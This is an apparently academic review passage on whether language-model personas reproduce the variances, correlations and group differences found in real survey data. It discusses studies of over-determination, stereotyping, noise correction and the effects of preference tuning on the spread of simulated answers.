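Kumagae and Kaneko designed a test for what the score leaves out. They treat a respondent's answers to 100 questions as a point and measure how far each real person in a group, such as women aged 30 to 39, is from the nearest simulated respondent. They then divide the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances to the nearest other real person. A second human sample gets a ratio of 1.00, and a higher ratio means that some people have no simulated counterpart.

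The results for groups of 100 were:

| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Independent draws from the human distributions | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Every language model did worse than drawing each answer independently at random from the human distribution for that question. The comparison is harsh because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the two statistical generators to the same people they tested them on. Wrong marginal distributions also worsen the ratio, so they adjusted the simulated answers to match the human distribution for each question. On the World Values Survey, the models then scored between 1.13 and 1.15, slightly better than independent draws but clearly worse than the copula, which reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions. This suggests that the models'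 answers contain some real structure within groups, but less than pairwise correlations alone would supply.

The models received one question at a time, with up to three of the persona's earlier answers in the prompt. Giving them all the earlier answers lowered the ratio for every model on both surveys, though never to the copula's level. This supports putting the whole questionnaire into one conversation, though that alone isn't enough.

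### Too weak on one topic, too strong on another

Attitudes are often, but not always, more strongly correlated in simulated populations than in real ones. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4 to generate 30 simulated respondents for each of the 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey, based on 14 demographic details. They used Cramér's V to measure associations among responses to eight statements about the effects of immigration, and among responses to 19 questions about whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion can be justified.

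The simulated associations between immigration attitudes were too weak, by an average of 0.167 when the model received the questionnaire in parts and 0.123 when it received everything in a single call. Those between moral attitudes were slightly too strong, by 0.060 and 0.018 respectively. The pattern of simulated associations also differed from the human pattern. The two correlated at 0.28 to 0.42 for immigration and 0.57 to 0.69 for morals, while a resample of the real respondents reached at least 0.998.

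Much of the problem with the immigration items is that simulated respondents disagree too little. Nearly every simulated Singaporean agreed that immigrants fill important jobs, whereas real opinion was divided, and an item that everyone answers the same way can't be associated with other items. Lam and colleagues had to leave out items with no variation, and across all 27 items the simulated standard deviation was less than a quarter of the human one. Part of the human association may come from people who answered "hard to say" throughout, because Cramér's V counts any tendency for two answers to occur together. Cramér's V also has no sign, so it can't show whether the simulated opinions are associated in the right direction.

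The single call matched the human associations better on both topics. This result doesn't show how much separate calls matter, because the version split into parts still presented all eight immigration statements together.

Correlations between simulated attitudes can have the right overall strength and still differ from those in the real population. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) introduced the "self-correlation distance", the square root of the summed squared differences between a human and a simulated correlation matrix (the Frobenius norm of the difference). Libovický gave 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking all the questions in a single conversation per run and treating each run as a respondent.

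The distances between models and human populations ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1, while those between pairs of countries ranged from 0.64 (China and Iran) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran). So the models' correlation matrices were further from the American one than Iran's was. When LLaMA 3 reasoned before answering, its correlations were about as strong overall as Americans' (a norm of 1.70, compared with roughly 1.66), but the distance was still 1.29 because the strong correlations were between the wrong attitudes. When Mistral reasoned first and sampled its answers, its average answers were the most accurate of any setup, but its distance was 1.62 and its correlations were much too strong.

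Libovický used no personas, however. His correlations describe how a model's answers vary from one conversation to the next, and there is no reason to expect this variation to resemble the differences between Americans. The study is stronger evidence that accurate averages don't guarantee accurate correlations than it is evidence about demographic personas.

### Believing and sharing false claims

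Some of the largest excesses come from research on misinformation. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) uses three online surveys, two American and one Korean, in which people rated how accurate they thought various false claims were and how willing they were to share them. Several language models then answered the same questions from profiles of each respondent's demographics, attitudes, media habits and the people they discussed such matters with.

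People often share things they don't believe, for amusement or to show which side they are on. The simulated respondents hardly did. The rank correlations between belief and sharing were:

| | Respondents | Humans | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health (US) | 486 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Climate change (US) | 377 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Pandemic politics (South Korea) | 708 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Reordering or summarising the profile made little difference. The profile also predicted the simulated answers far too well. In regressions, its details explained between 58% and 87% of the variance in the simulated answers, compared with between 4% and 23% in the human ones. Facts about a person's discussion partners helped to predict the human answers but hardly helped to predict the simulated ones.

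These figures are higher than one language model would produce, because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all the models before computing the correlations. Suppose 65% of the variance in each model's answers comes from a signal that belief and sharing have in common, and the rest is noise. The correlation between belief and sharing is then 0.65 for a single model. Averaging ten models cuts the noise variance to a tenth and raises the correlation to 0.95, even though each model's answers are unchanged. The human respondents' answers were not averaged in this way. The models' correlation probably does exceed the human one, since the models answered the two questions in separate calls and their answers still agreed so closely, but the table doesn't show how large the difference is for any one model.

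### Knowing which attitudes go together

The best evidence on the other side comes from Ma and Powell's *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025). In their survey, 376 Americans rated their agreement with 64 statements on a wide range of public issues. Ma and Powell then gave GPT-4o a hypothetical person's answer to one statement and asked it to predict that person's answer to another. They used 20,160 prompts, one for each of the five possible answers to each statement, paired with each of the 63 other statements.

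Across 2,016 pairs of statements, the correlations between the answers in the prompts and GPT-4o's predictions closely tracked the correlations among Americans' own answers, at 0.80. The figure was still 0.77 for pairs with dissimilar wording, such as climate policy and gun ownership, so GPT-4o wasn't simply matching similar wording.

GPT-4o's correlations were nevertheless far too extreme. Correlations among people ranged from −0.65 to 0.76 and mostly lay near the middle, while GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1. We should expect this from a well-informed guesser. Suppose two statements have the same mean of 3 and the same spread, and correlate at 0.3. For people who answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the first, the average answers to the second are then 2.4, 2.7, 3.0, 3.3 and 3.6. Suppose a guesser knows these averages and sees a person's first answer in the prompt. If it gives the nearest whole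 number for the second, it will answer 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. These guesses correlate at 0.89 with the first answers, even though the guesser knows the relationship is weak. Ma and Powell ran GPT-4o at a temperature of nearly zero, so it gave its most likely answer almost every time.

Simulating a population requires more than this kind of knowledge. A correlation of 0.3 means that one answer accounts for only 9% of the variance in the other, so a simulation has to vary its answers widely around the best guess, and by the right amount. It also has to generate the first answer, because a demographic persona includes no opinions. Ma and Powell's 20,160 prompts each supplied a hypothetical opinion and no demographics.

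*Beyond Demographics* (2024) tested both kinds of prompt. The researchers used a human survey on 64 topics to identify related beliefs, then had language models answer as the respondents. Demographic descriptions alone did not align the models' opinions with the human ones. Adding a single belief greatly improved the match on related topics but not on unrelated ones. Argyle and colleagues' early success with pattern correspondence also relied on prompts containing many real answers. The positive and negative results are therefore compatible. A language model may have learned the association between opposition to gun control and scepticism about climate policy and still, when given only people's age, sex and education, produce a simulated public in which these opinions correlate far too strongly.

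### Could unreliable human answers explain the excess?

The most serious objection to all these comparisons is that people answer surveys carelessly. They misread questions, click the wrong option or have no firm opinion, which lowers the correlations between their answers. If a language model doesn't reproduce these errors, its correlations will be higher than the observed human ones even if it matches people's underlying opinions exactly.

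Suppose each answer is a stable opinion plus random error, and the errors on different questions are unrelated. The errors then add nothing to the covariance between two answers but do add to the variance of each, so the correlation falls. An item's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the stable opinion. With ρ for the correlation between the stable opinions and rel(X) and rel(Y) for the reliabilities, the observed correlation is

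$$r_{XY}=\rho_{XY}\sqrt{\operatorname{rel}(X)\,\operatorname{rel}(Y)}$$

If two attitudes have a true correlation of 0.33 and each is measured with a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.33 × 0.6, or about 0.20. A model that reproduced the true correlation without noise would therefore look too constrained, because its correlation would be about 1.7 times the observed one. A reliability of 0.6 is realistic. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) uses a retest correlation of 0.612 from Twin-2K-500, a dataset of about 2,000 Americans that includes repeated answers to the same questions.

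Noise of this size could account for several of the cases where simulated correlations exceed human ones. The average correlation between items in the Lithuanian study was 0.36 for the median text-generating model and 0.25 for the same 100 employees, a ratio of only 1.4. The higher constraint that Barrie and Cerina found could also come partly from noise. If 52 items all correlate at 0.10, raising their reliability from 0.6 to 1 increases the first component's share of the variance from 12% to 18%. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports cross-issue correlations between 1.6 and 4.6 times the human ones, and noise could explain only the lower end of that range.

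The misinformation results are mixed. Dividing the human correlations by 0.612 gives corrected values of 0.99 for public health, 0.68 for climate change and 0.56 for pandemic politics. The simulated correlation for public health (0.93) is below the corrected human value, but those for climate change (0.96) and pandemic politics (0.75) are still well above theirs. The correction probably goes too far, since 0.99 would mean that believing a health claim and being willing to share it are practically the same thing. People who tick high numbers throughout a questionnaire make errors that are related across questions, which raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it.

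Noise cannot explain the missing secondary dimensions. If all items have the same reliability, written rel, the observed correlation matrix is

$$R_{\text{observed}}=\operatorname{rel}\cdot R_{\text{true}}+(1-\operatorname{rel})\,I$$

where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Both matrices have the same principal components in the same order, and only their strengths differ. With a reliability of 0.6, a second component that accounts for as much variance as 2.2 items in the observed answers would account for as much as 3.0 without the noise. Removing human error would therefore make the secondary dimensions stronger, and their absence from the simulated answers harder to excuse.

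Noise is also unlikely to explain why twice as many pairs of Lithuanian subscales were too similar in the average simulated sample as among the employees. The test for similarity divides the correlations between two subscales by the correlations within them, so if noise weakens all the correlations by the same factor, the factor cancels out. Unequal reliabilities could affect the result, but they would have to differ a great deal to explain a doubling. Uniform noise doesn't affect the audit's correlation score either, on which the best language model scored 0.81 and a Gaussian copula 0.95.

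*Plausible but Not Valid* instead attributes the excess to simulated answers using too little of the scale. A narrow spread can't raise correlations by itself, because halving every answer's distance from the item's mean halves the standard deviations but leaves the correlations unchanged. Correlations rise only if the lost variation is mostly specific to single items, as random error is. This explanation is therefore largely the same as the noise objection.

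Noise doesn't explain Williams and colleagues' findings either. Random errors nearly vanish when researchers average over a whole group, which is why two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.999. For the Singaporean immigration attitudes, correcting for noise widens the gap between simulated and human associations. The simulated associations were already weaker than those observed in humans, and the observed associations probably understate the true ones.

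Random error in the human answers also can't explain why holding the persona traits constant removes a larger share of the simulated covariance than of the human covariance. Such error increases the variance of the human answers but not their covariance, either within or between groups.

Whether to correct for noise depends on the purpose. The uncorrected comparison is right for a researcher who wants to replace a survey with simulated answers, because those answers will be analysed like survey data and should contain as much noise. The corrected comparison is fairer when the question is whether a language model accurately represents how opinions are related. It requires the reliability of the study's own items, which means asking some people the same questions twice. The simulated respondents need a retest too, because their answers vary from run to run and the amount of excess correlation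 that noise can explain depends on the ratio of the two reliabilities. With a human reliability of 0.6, noise would explain simulated correlations 1.7 times as large as human ones if the simulated answers had a reliability of 1, but only 1.5 times as large if they had a reliability of 0.9.

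## How much of each answer the persona's attributes determine

A persona's age, party or religion should predict its answers about as well as the same attributes predict real people's answers. If they predict the simulated answers much better, the simulation has a problem called over-determination. Researchers can test for it by running the same regression on both sets of answers.

How well attributes predict real people's answers depends heavily on the question. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten datasets in which people judged short texts, for example for toxicity or politeness. These people's recorded attributes explained at most 10.6% of the variance in their judgments. In the 2012 US presidential election, similar attributes, including political attitudes, explained about 72% of the variance in votes. A simulation may therefore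 be accurate when its personas' attributes nearly determine their votes, but the same degree of determination would be a serious error for most other questions.

### A matched test with 14,000 Europeans

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) created one simulated respondent for each of 14,000 people in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each prompt contained 31 facts from the person's survey record: their country, nine details of their circumstances (such as age, education and health) and their ratings of 21 personal values (such as following rules or caring for nature). Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions, each in a separate call, on subjects including trust, immigration, climate change and religion.

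Suchecki and Florès used the 31 attributes to predict the answers from each source, always testing the regression on respondents it had not been fitted to. The attributes explained 19.2% of the variance in people's answers, 69.5% in Gemini's and 73.1% in GPT-5-mini's. A share like this can be high simply because a model's answers vary little, so they also expressed the explained variance in human units:

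$$\text{explained variance}=R^2\times\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{simulated answers})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{human answers})}$$

Averaged over the 15 questions, the results were:

| | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance left unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The persona's attributes therefore account for 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. One of the largest gaps was on whether children should learn obedience and respect for authority. On this question, the attributes explained 1.22 units of variance in each model's answers, compared with 0.23 in people's. The models' figure is larger than the total variance in people's answers. Two thirds of the explained variance in GPT-5-mini's answers came from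 one of the persona's values, following rules and doing what one is told.

Both models rely heavily on attributes whose wording resembles the question. On whether the government should reduce income differences, the value of equal treatment supplied 67% of GPT-5-mini's explained variance and 14% of people's. Among people, the best predictor was country. Suchecki and Florès divided the explained variance among the attributes by averaging what each one adds when they enter the regression in different orders:

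| | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.037 |
| Circumstances | 0.059 | 0.221 | 0.081 |
| Personal values | 0.072 | 0.310 | 0.351 |

For GPT-5-mini, country and circumstances together account for 0.118, almost the same as the 0.119 for people, so all of its excess over the human figure comes from the personal values. For Gemini, they account for 0.308, 2.6 times the human figure. The headline numbers are therefore weaker evidence about purely demographic personas than they seem. The values also came last in every prompt, right before the question, and Suchecki and Florès did not try another order.

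Noise in the human answers can't explain the overall gap. Dividing each R² by an assumed reliability corrects for noise that no attribute can predict, such as careless clicks. If people's answers have a reliability of 0.7, the human figure rises from 0.192 to 0.274, compared with 0.880 for GPT-5-mini after correcting for its variation between runs. For the typical question, noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the variance in people's answers to close the gap.

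The simulated answers correlated with those of the matched individuals at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A perfect simulated sample, in which each respondent answered like a randomly chosen person with the same 31 attributes, would score lower. Its answers would have only the part predictable from those attributes in common with the matched individuals' answers, so the correlation would be about 0.19, the human R². A model that always gave the expected answer for the profile would score about 0.44, the square root of 0.19. Judging a simulated sample by how well it matches individuals therefore favors models whose answers are over-determined by the attributes.

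### Counting effective dimensions

If a few attributes drive the answers to many questions, those answers will also be strongly correlated. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns the answers contain. It uses the eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix, which are the variances of its principal components:

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

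With two questions that correlate at r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r, so the ratio is 4 / (2 + 2r²), or 2 / (1 + r²). This gives 2 dimensions if the answers are unrelated, 1.6 if they correlate at 0.5, and 1 if they correlate perfectly. For any number of questions p, the eigenvalues add up to p and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix. The formula therefore simplifies to

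$$PR=\frac{p}{1+(p-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

where the last term is the average squared correlation between two different questions.

The participation ratio, which has a maximum of 15, was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. These ratios correspond to a typical (root-mean-square) correlation between questions of about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. The ratio does not show whether the questions that are correlated in the models' answers are the same ones that are correlated in people's.

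Random error weakens correlations and so raises the participation ratio. Suchecki and Florès therefore understate the effect of noise when they treat reliability and dimensionality as separate issues. If every human answer had a reliability of 0.7, people's underlying opinions would have about 7.1 effective dimensions instead of 9.67, and with a reliability of 0.6 they would have about 5.9. The same correction lowers GPT-5-mini's figure to about 4.1. The models' answers probably have fewer dimensions than people's opinions, but the claim that they have only about half as many depends on counting random error in people's answers as opinion.

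### Asking again and withholding attributes

Asking the same persona several times recovers little of the missing variation. Suchecki and Florès put the 15 questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas, and two runs gave the same answer 70.5% of the time. The variance between runs was 0.098 in human units, only 12% of the variance that the persona leaves unexplained among people. These random changes also can't reproduce the relationships between people's answers to different questions, because changes in separate calls are unrelated from one question to the next.

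A second experiment withheld the three attributes that had contributed most to GPT-5-mini's answers on each question. Deleting them reduced the explained variance from 0.427 to 0.230, and marking them as "not recorded" reduced it to 0.219. The similar results suggest that the loss of information mattered much more than the shorter prompt.

GPT-5-mini partly compensated for the deletion by relying more on the other 28 attributes. They explained 0.184 of the variance when the model received the whole persona and 0.230 after the deletion. In an earlier run that withheld only the strongest attribute, the second strongest became the strongest for 13 of the 15 questions.

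When personas include less information, the total variance of an accurate simulation's answers should stay the same, because the people being simulated haven't changed. The unexplained part should grow by as much as the explained part shrinks, since the less we know about someone, the wider the range of answers they might give. In GPT-5-mini's answers, the total fell from 0.613 to 0.428, and the unexplained part rose only from 0.186 to 0.198. The share of answers that fell on the most common option rose from 45% to 55%. A model whose answers become more uniform when it has less information is likely to do badly with the short descriptions in most demographic personas.

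### Stereotyping by demographics

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested personas without a list of personal values. They gave two Claude and two Llama models ten questions from the American General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. The personas for the General Social Survey specified age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. Those for the World Values Survey came from 63 countries and specified country, age group, sex, education and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside.

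Their stereotyping index compares how much of the variance in the answers lies between groups in each source:

$$\Delta\eta^2=\eta^2_{\text{model}}-\eta^2_{\text{human}},\qquad \eta^2=\frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{total variance}}$$

Political views explain about 1.5% of the variance in Americans' answers about their confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variance in the simulated answers. The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. On whether it is better for men to work and women to look after the home, political views explain about 10% of the real variance and 60% to 69% of the simulated variance.

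Most of the differences are much smaller. The median index on the American questions was between 0.026 and 0.104, depending on the model and the prompt, and part of that is probably an artefact of sample size. Even if k groups in a sample of n people don't differ at all, η² averages (k − 1)/(n − 1), because chance differences between the group averages count as variance between groups. With seven political categories and about 100 simulated respondents per question, that average is 0.06. The human figures come from the full surveys, where this bias is negligible. Sample size could therefore account for much of a median index of 0.05, but not for the result for banks.

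The same caution applies to the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. With around 14 simulated people in each political category, chance alone will often change the order of the groups. But some errors are too large to be due to chance. On the World Values Survey question about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real groups with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while the simulated groups differed by 74 points (95% confidence interval 60 to 86).

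Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a demographic lookup table. For each respondent, the table predicts the most common answer among real people with the same main attributes, or among a broader group if fewer than 20 people share them. They built the table from half of the survey respondents and tested it on the other half. On the American questions, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly. The best model tied with it, and the smallest model scored 49.6%. On the World Values Survey, the table predicted 38.8% of answers correctly, compared with 17% to 25% for the models when they gave a single answer.

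This test is useful for anyone who wants to predict individuals, but it unfairly penalizes a simulated sample. If 60% of a group agree with a statement, the table predicts "agree" for everyone and is right 60% of the time. A simulation that correctly makes 60% of its personas agree should score lower than the table, because it will match a random member of the group only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

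In a fairer comparison, the models give a probability for each answer and are penalised for giving a low probability to the person's actual answer. The human-based predictions still did better, but only slightly in some cases. Their average penalty on the American questions was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for both Claude models, and on the World Values Survey it was 1.85, compared with 1.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The human-based predictions also drew on real answers to the same questions, an advantage that a researcher hoping to avoid a survey would not have.

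*The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured over-determination by comparing pairs of people. Among 124 Americans, similarity in demographics correlated only weakly with similarity in answers, at 0.13. The correlation was about 0.27 when GPT-4o simulated demographic personas, but close to the human level with some richer personas.

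### How groups can be both flattened and exaggerated

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four language models with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. They concluded that the models misportray and flatten groups, and traced both problems to how developers train current models. They also warned that identity prompts can essentialize, or treat an identity as if it fixed what a person is like.

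Chen and colleagues say they found the opposite of flattening, a caricature in which identity matters too much. The two findings are compatible because they use the word differently. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson mean that the members of a group come out too much alike, whereas Chen and colleagues mean that the differences between groups disappear. Variance, like covariance, has a part within groups and a part between them, and a model can shrink the first while it enlarges the second:

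| | Between groups | Within groups | Total | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 10% |
| Model with too little variation within groups | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 33% |
| Model with too much variation between groups | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 25% |
| Model with both errors | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 60% |

The stereotyping index can be high even when a model gets every difference between groups right, as in the second row, so a positive index is not enough to show that a model exaggerates those differences. Suchecki and Florès provide better evidence because they report both parts of the variance in human units. In both of their models, the part explained by the persona grew and the rest shrank, as in the last row.

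"Exaggeration" is also slightly misleading, because it suggests that the models enlarge real differences. The correlations and slopes that Suchecki and Florès report imply that only about half of the variance that personas explain in Gemini's answers, and a little over two fifths in GPT-5-mini's, follows the pattern found among people. The rest consists of differences between profiles that do not appear in the regression on real people's answers.

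A group's simulated answers can also be too uniform around either the right average or the wrong one. Suppose retired people rate their satisfaction with life at 7 out of 10 on average, but their individual answers vary widely. If every retired persona answers 7, the simulation has the right mean but no variation. If they all answer 4, perhaps because much of what people write about old age is gloomy, the model has applied a stereotype and the mean is wrong too. Adding realistic variation would fix the first simulation, but the second would still have the wrong mean.

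Suchecki and Florès found that GPT-5-mini's average for life satisfaction was within 0.02 human standard deviations of the real one. Its answers to that question also stayed close to the expected answer for each profile, with an average squared distance of 0.14 in human-variance units, compared with 0.78 for real people. On obedience, GPT-5-mini's personas were further from the expected answers than real people were, with a distance of 1.11 compared with 0.77, even after they removed the difference in overall averages. Overall averages were often wrong too, by 0.44 human standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini on the typical question. For example, GPT-5-mini's personas thought other people fairer and more helpful than real respondents did, by about one standard deviation in each case.

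### Results that fit less well

Simulated groups sometimes differ no more than real groups do. Attributes explained 21% of the variance in real people's interest in politics, but only 10% in Gemini's answers and 5% in GPT-5-mini's. Gemini chose "quite interested" for 80% of its personas and GPT-5-mini for 89%, compared with 33% of people, so the models' answers varied less both within groups and between them. GPT-5-mini also understated the role of country across the 15 questions as a whole. In the Lithuanian audit, changing one detail of a profile moved the answers by about as much as the real groups differed, or less.

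A study of American answers to the World Values Survey seems to contradict the idea that personas determine too much of each answer. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared how Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B answered 31 questions with and without eight demographic attributes in the prompt. Adding the attributes changed the share of correctly predicted answers from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama and from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions, and the largest shifts tended to occur in small subgroups, where chance has the most influence.

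However, accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change, because new errors can offset new correct answers. Taday Morocho and colleagues didn't measure how strongly the attributes predicted the simulated answers, so their study can't show whether over-determination occurred. The two models are small, one of them is several years old, and the personas did not include party or political views, which account for the largest effects in the American part of the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. The study does show that a persona sometimes adds little useful information about how a particular person will answer.

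Much of that information was never in the prompt. Even 31 attributes left about 81% of the variance in the Europeans' answers unexplained. If those answers had a reliability of 0.7, noise would account for 30 percentage points of this, leaving about 51 for stable differences between people that the attributes don't predict. A language model can't tell which of these differences apply to the person behind the profile, so it can only invent them, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė pointed out.

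## What instruction tuning and preference tuning do to simulated populations

Real people who share a persona's attributes disagree with one another, so an accurate model has to vary its answers when given the same persona repeatedly. Base models' training encourages this to some extent, because predicting text by many different writers requires spreading probability over the different things people write. Instruction tuning and preference tuning train the model to give a good response to each request, which can remove the variation that a simulated population needs.

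### How preference tuning sharpens a split in opinion

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out how strong this effect should be. In the usual form of preference tuning, developers look for the probabilities π that maximise

$$\operatorname{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

where r(y) is the reward for response y and π_ref is the model before preference tuning. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best π is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), so a small β magnifies any difference in reward.

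The rewards come from people who compare pairs of responses. If a share p of them prefers y to y′, the standard statistical model for such comparisons sets the difference in reward at ln(p / (1 − p)). Substituting this gives

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}=\frac{\pi_{ref}(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Preference tuning, whether by RLHF or DPO, therefore raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues put the usual β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100.

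Suppose that 60% of raters prefer one of two answers and that the starting model gives both the same probability. With β = 0.1, the odds of 1.5 become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the tuned model gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time. With β = 0.01, a split of 51 to 49 produces the same result. If the starting model instead gave the majority's answer only 10% of the time, the tuned model would give it about 86% of the time with the 60% split and β = 0.1.

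Sharpening may be desirable in a chatbot. Slocum and colleagues mention that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. Sharpening then filters out error, as a majority vote would. In a simulated survey, however, researchers want to reproduce the disagreement.

The formula describes the optimum of the training objective, which real training may not reach. Its p is the share of raters who prefer a response, not the share of the public who hold an opinion. The two are equal only if raters always prefer the response they agree with. Raters who see a persona prompt might instead prefer the answer they find most plausible for that persona, and tuning would then concentrate each persona's responses on that answer.

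### What sharpening would do to correlations

Slocum and colleagues did not study correlations between answers, but we can work out how sharpening would affect them. Imagine two groups of equal size and two statements. In one group 60% agree with each statement, and in the other 40% do. Within each group, people who agree with one statement are somewhat more likely to agree with the other. Suppose that a model starts from equal probabilities, that the raters' preferences for each group match these percentages, that β is 0.1, and that researchers ask about each statement in a separate call.

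| | People | Sharpened simulation |
|---|---|---|
| First group agreeing with each statement | 60% | 98% |
| Second group agreeing with each statement | 40% | 2% |
| Everyone agreeing with each statement | 50% | 50% |
| Variance of each answer | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Covariance within groups | 0.05 | 0 |
| Covariance between groups | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Correlation in the pooled sample | 0.24 | 0.93 |

The overall percentages and variance are both right, but the correlation is nearly four times too high and comes entirely from the difference between the groups. In this way, sharpening could produce the over-determination that Suchecki and Florès found.

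The effect depends on how many people in each group agree to begin with. If 60% of one group and 70% of the other agree, the same sharpening makes almost everyone in both groups agree. The answers then hardly vary, so their correlation becomes unstable or undefined. A single mechanism could therefore make some simulated attitudes correlate too strongly and others, such as the Singaporean views on immigration, too weakly.

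In the extreme case, every persona gives its most likely answer every time. Putting the whole questionnaire into one conversation then no longer helps, because the persona description already fixes the earlier answers that each later answer can depend on. Two personas with identical descriptions give identical answers throughout, so any covariance between answers comes only from differences between personas.

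### From Llama to Tulu 3

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compares checkpoints of Tulu 3, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. The Allen Institute for AI built Tulu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B base model and released a checkpoint after each stage of training: supervised instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

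Each checkpoint answered 10,000 questions in the role of World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries. Each persona was about 60 words long and described a respondent's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others, involvement in community life and position on two broad dimensions of values. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers, so the ideal ratio is 1.

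| Checkpoint | All countries | Five Western countries | Seven other countries | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After supervised tuning | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 51.2% |
| After DPO | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 50.6% |

Supervised tuning halved the spread, and the later stages hardly changed it. Supervised tuning also opened a gap between the Western countries (Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States) and the others, such as Brazil and Bangladesh. This gap was also between 0.20 and 0.43 in the other tuned models Ziaei tested, except the small Qwen 3.5 9B, where it was at most 0.08.

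This comparison can't rule out that preference tuning reduces variation, because it can't detect the sharpening that Slocum and colleagues describe. Ziaei used greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most likely answer. If tuning raises the probability of a persona's most likely answer from 40% to 99%, the greedy answer stays the same. All the spread in the table therefore comes from differences between prompts. The table shows that supervised tuning made the most likely answers of different personas more alike and that DPO did not, but it doesn't show how much the answers would vary if researchers sampled from the same persona repeatedly.

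The base model's ratio of 1.22 also looks too high. Ziaei estimated that an ideal predictor giving the expected answer for each persona would have a ratio of about 0.31, because the personas explain only a small part of people's answers. This is not an upper limit, since most likely answers can vary more than expected answers. But the base model's ratio was about four times as high, so much of its variation between personas was probably a response to persona details that don't affect real people's answers. Its average error on individual answers was 1.12 scale points, compared with 0.93 to 0.95 for the tuned checkpoints, yet its answer distributions were the most human-like of any model in the study.

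Ziaei tested sampling, but only on two models further trained on survey answers. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, where a model samples from its unmodified probabilities, changed 3.7% of the larger model's answers and raised its spread from 0.50 to 0.51. It changed 7.1% of the smaller model's answers and raised its spread from 0.62 to 0.65. Both models gave nearly all their probability to one answer per persona. We can't infer from these results how the base model or the Tulu 3 stages would respond to the same test.

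### Further training on survey answers

The two models in the temperature test came from an attempt to make simulations more accurate. Ziaei took the DPO checkpoint of Tulu 3, trained it further with DPO on real answers to 15 World Values Survey questions, and tested it on six others. For each persona, the preferred response was that person's own answer and the rejected response was another respondent's. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the spread fell from 0.64 to 0.50. Always giving the most common answer in each country would have been 63.2% accurate with no spread, so the model had moved partway toward that strategy.

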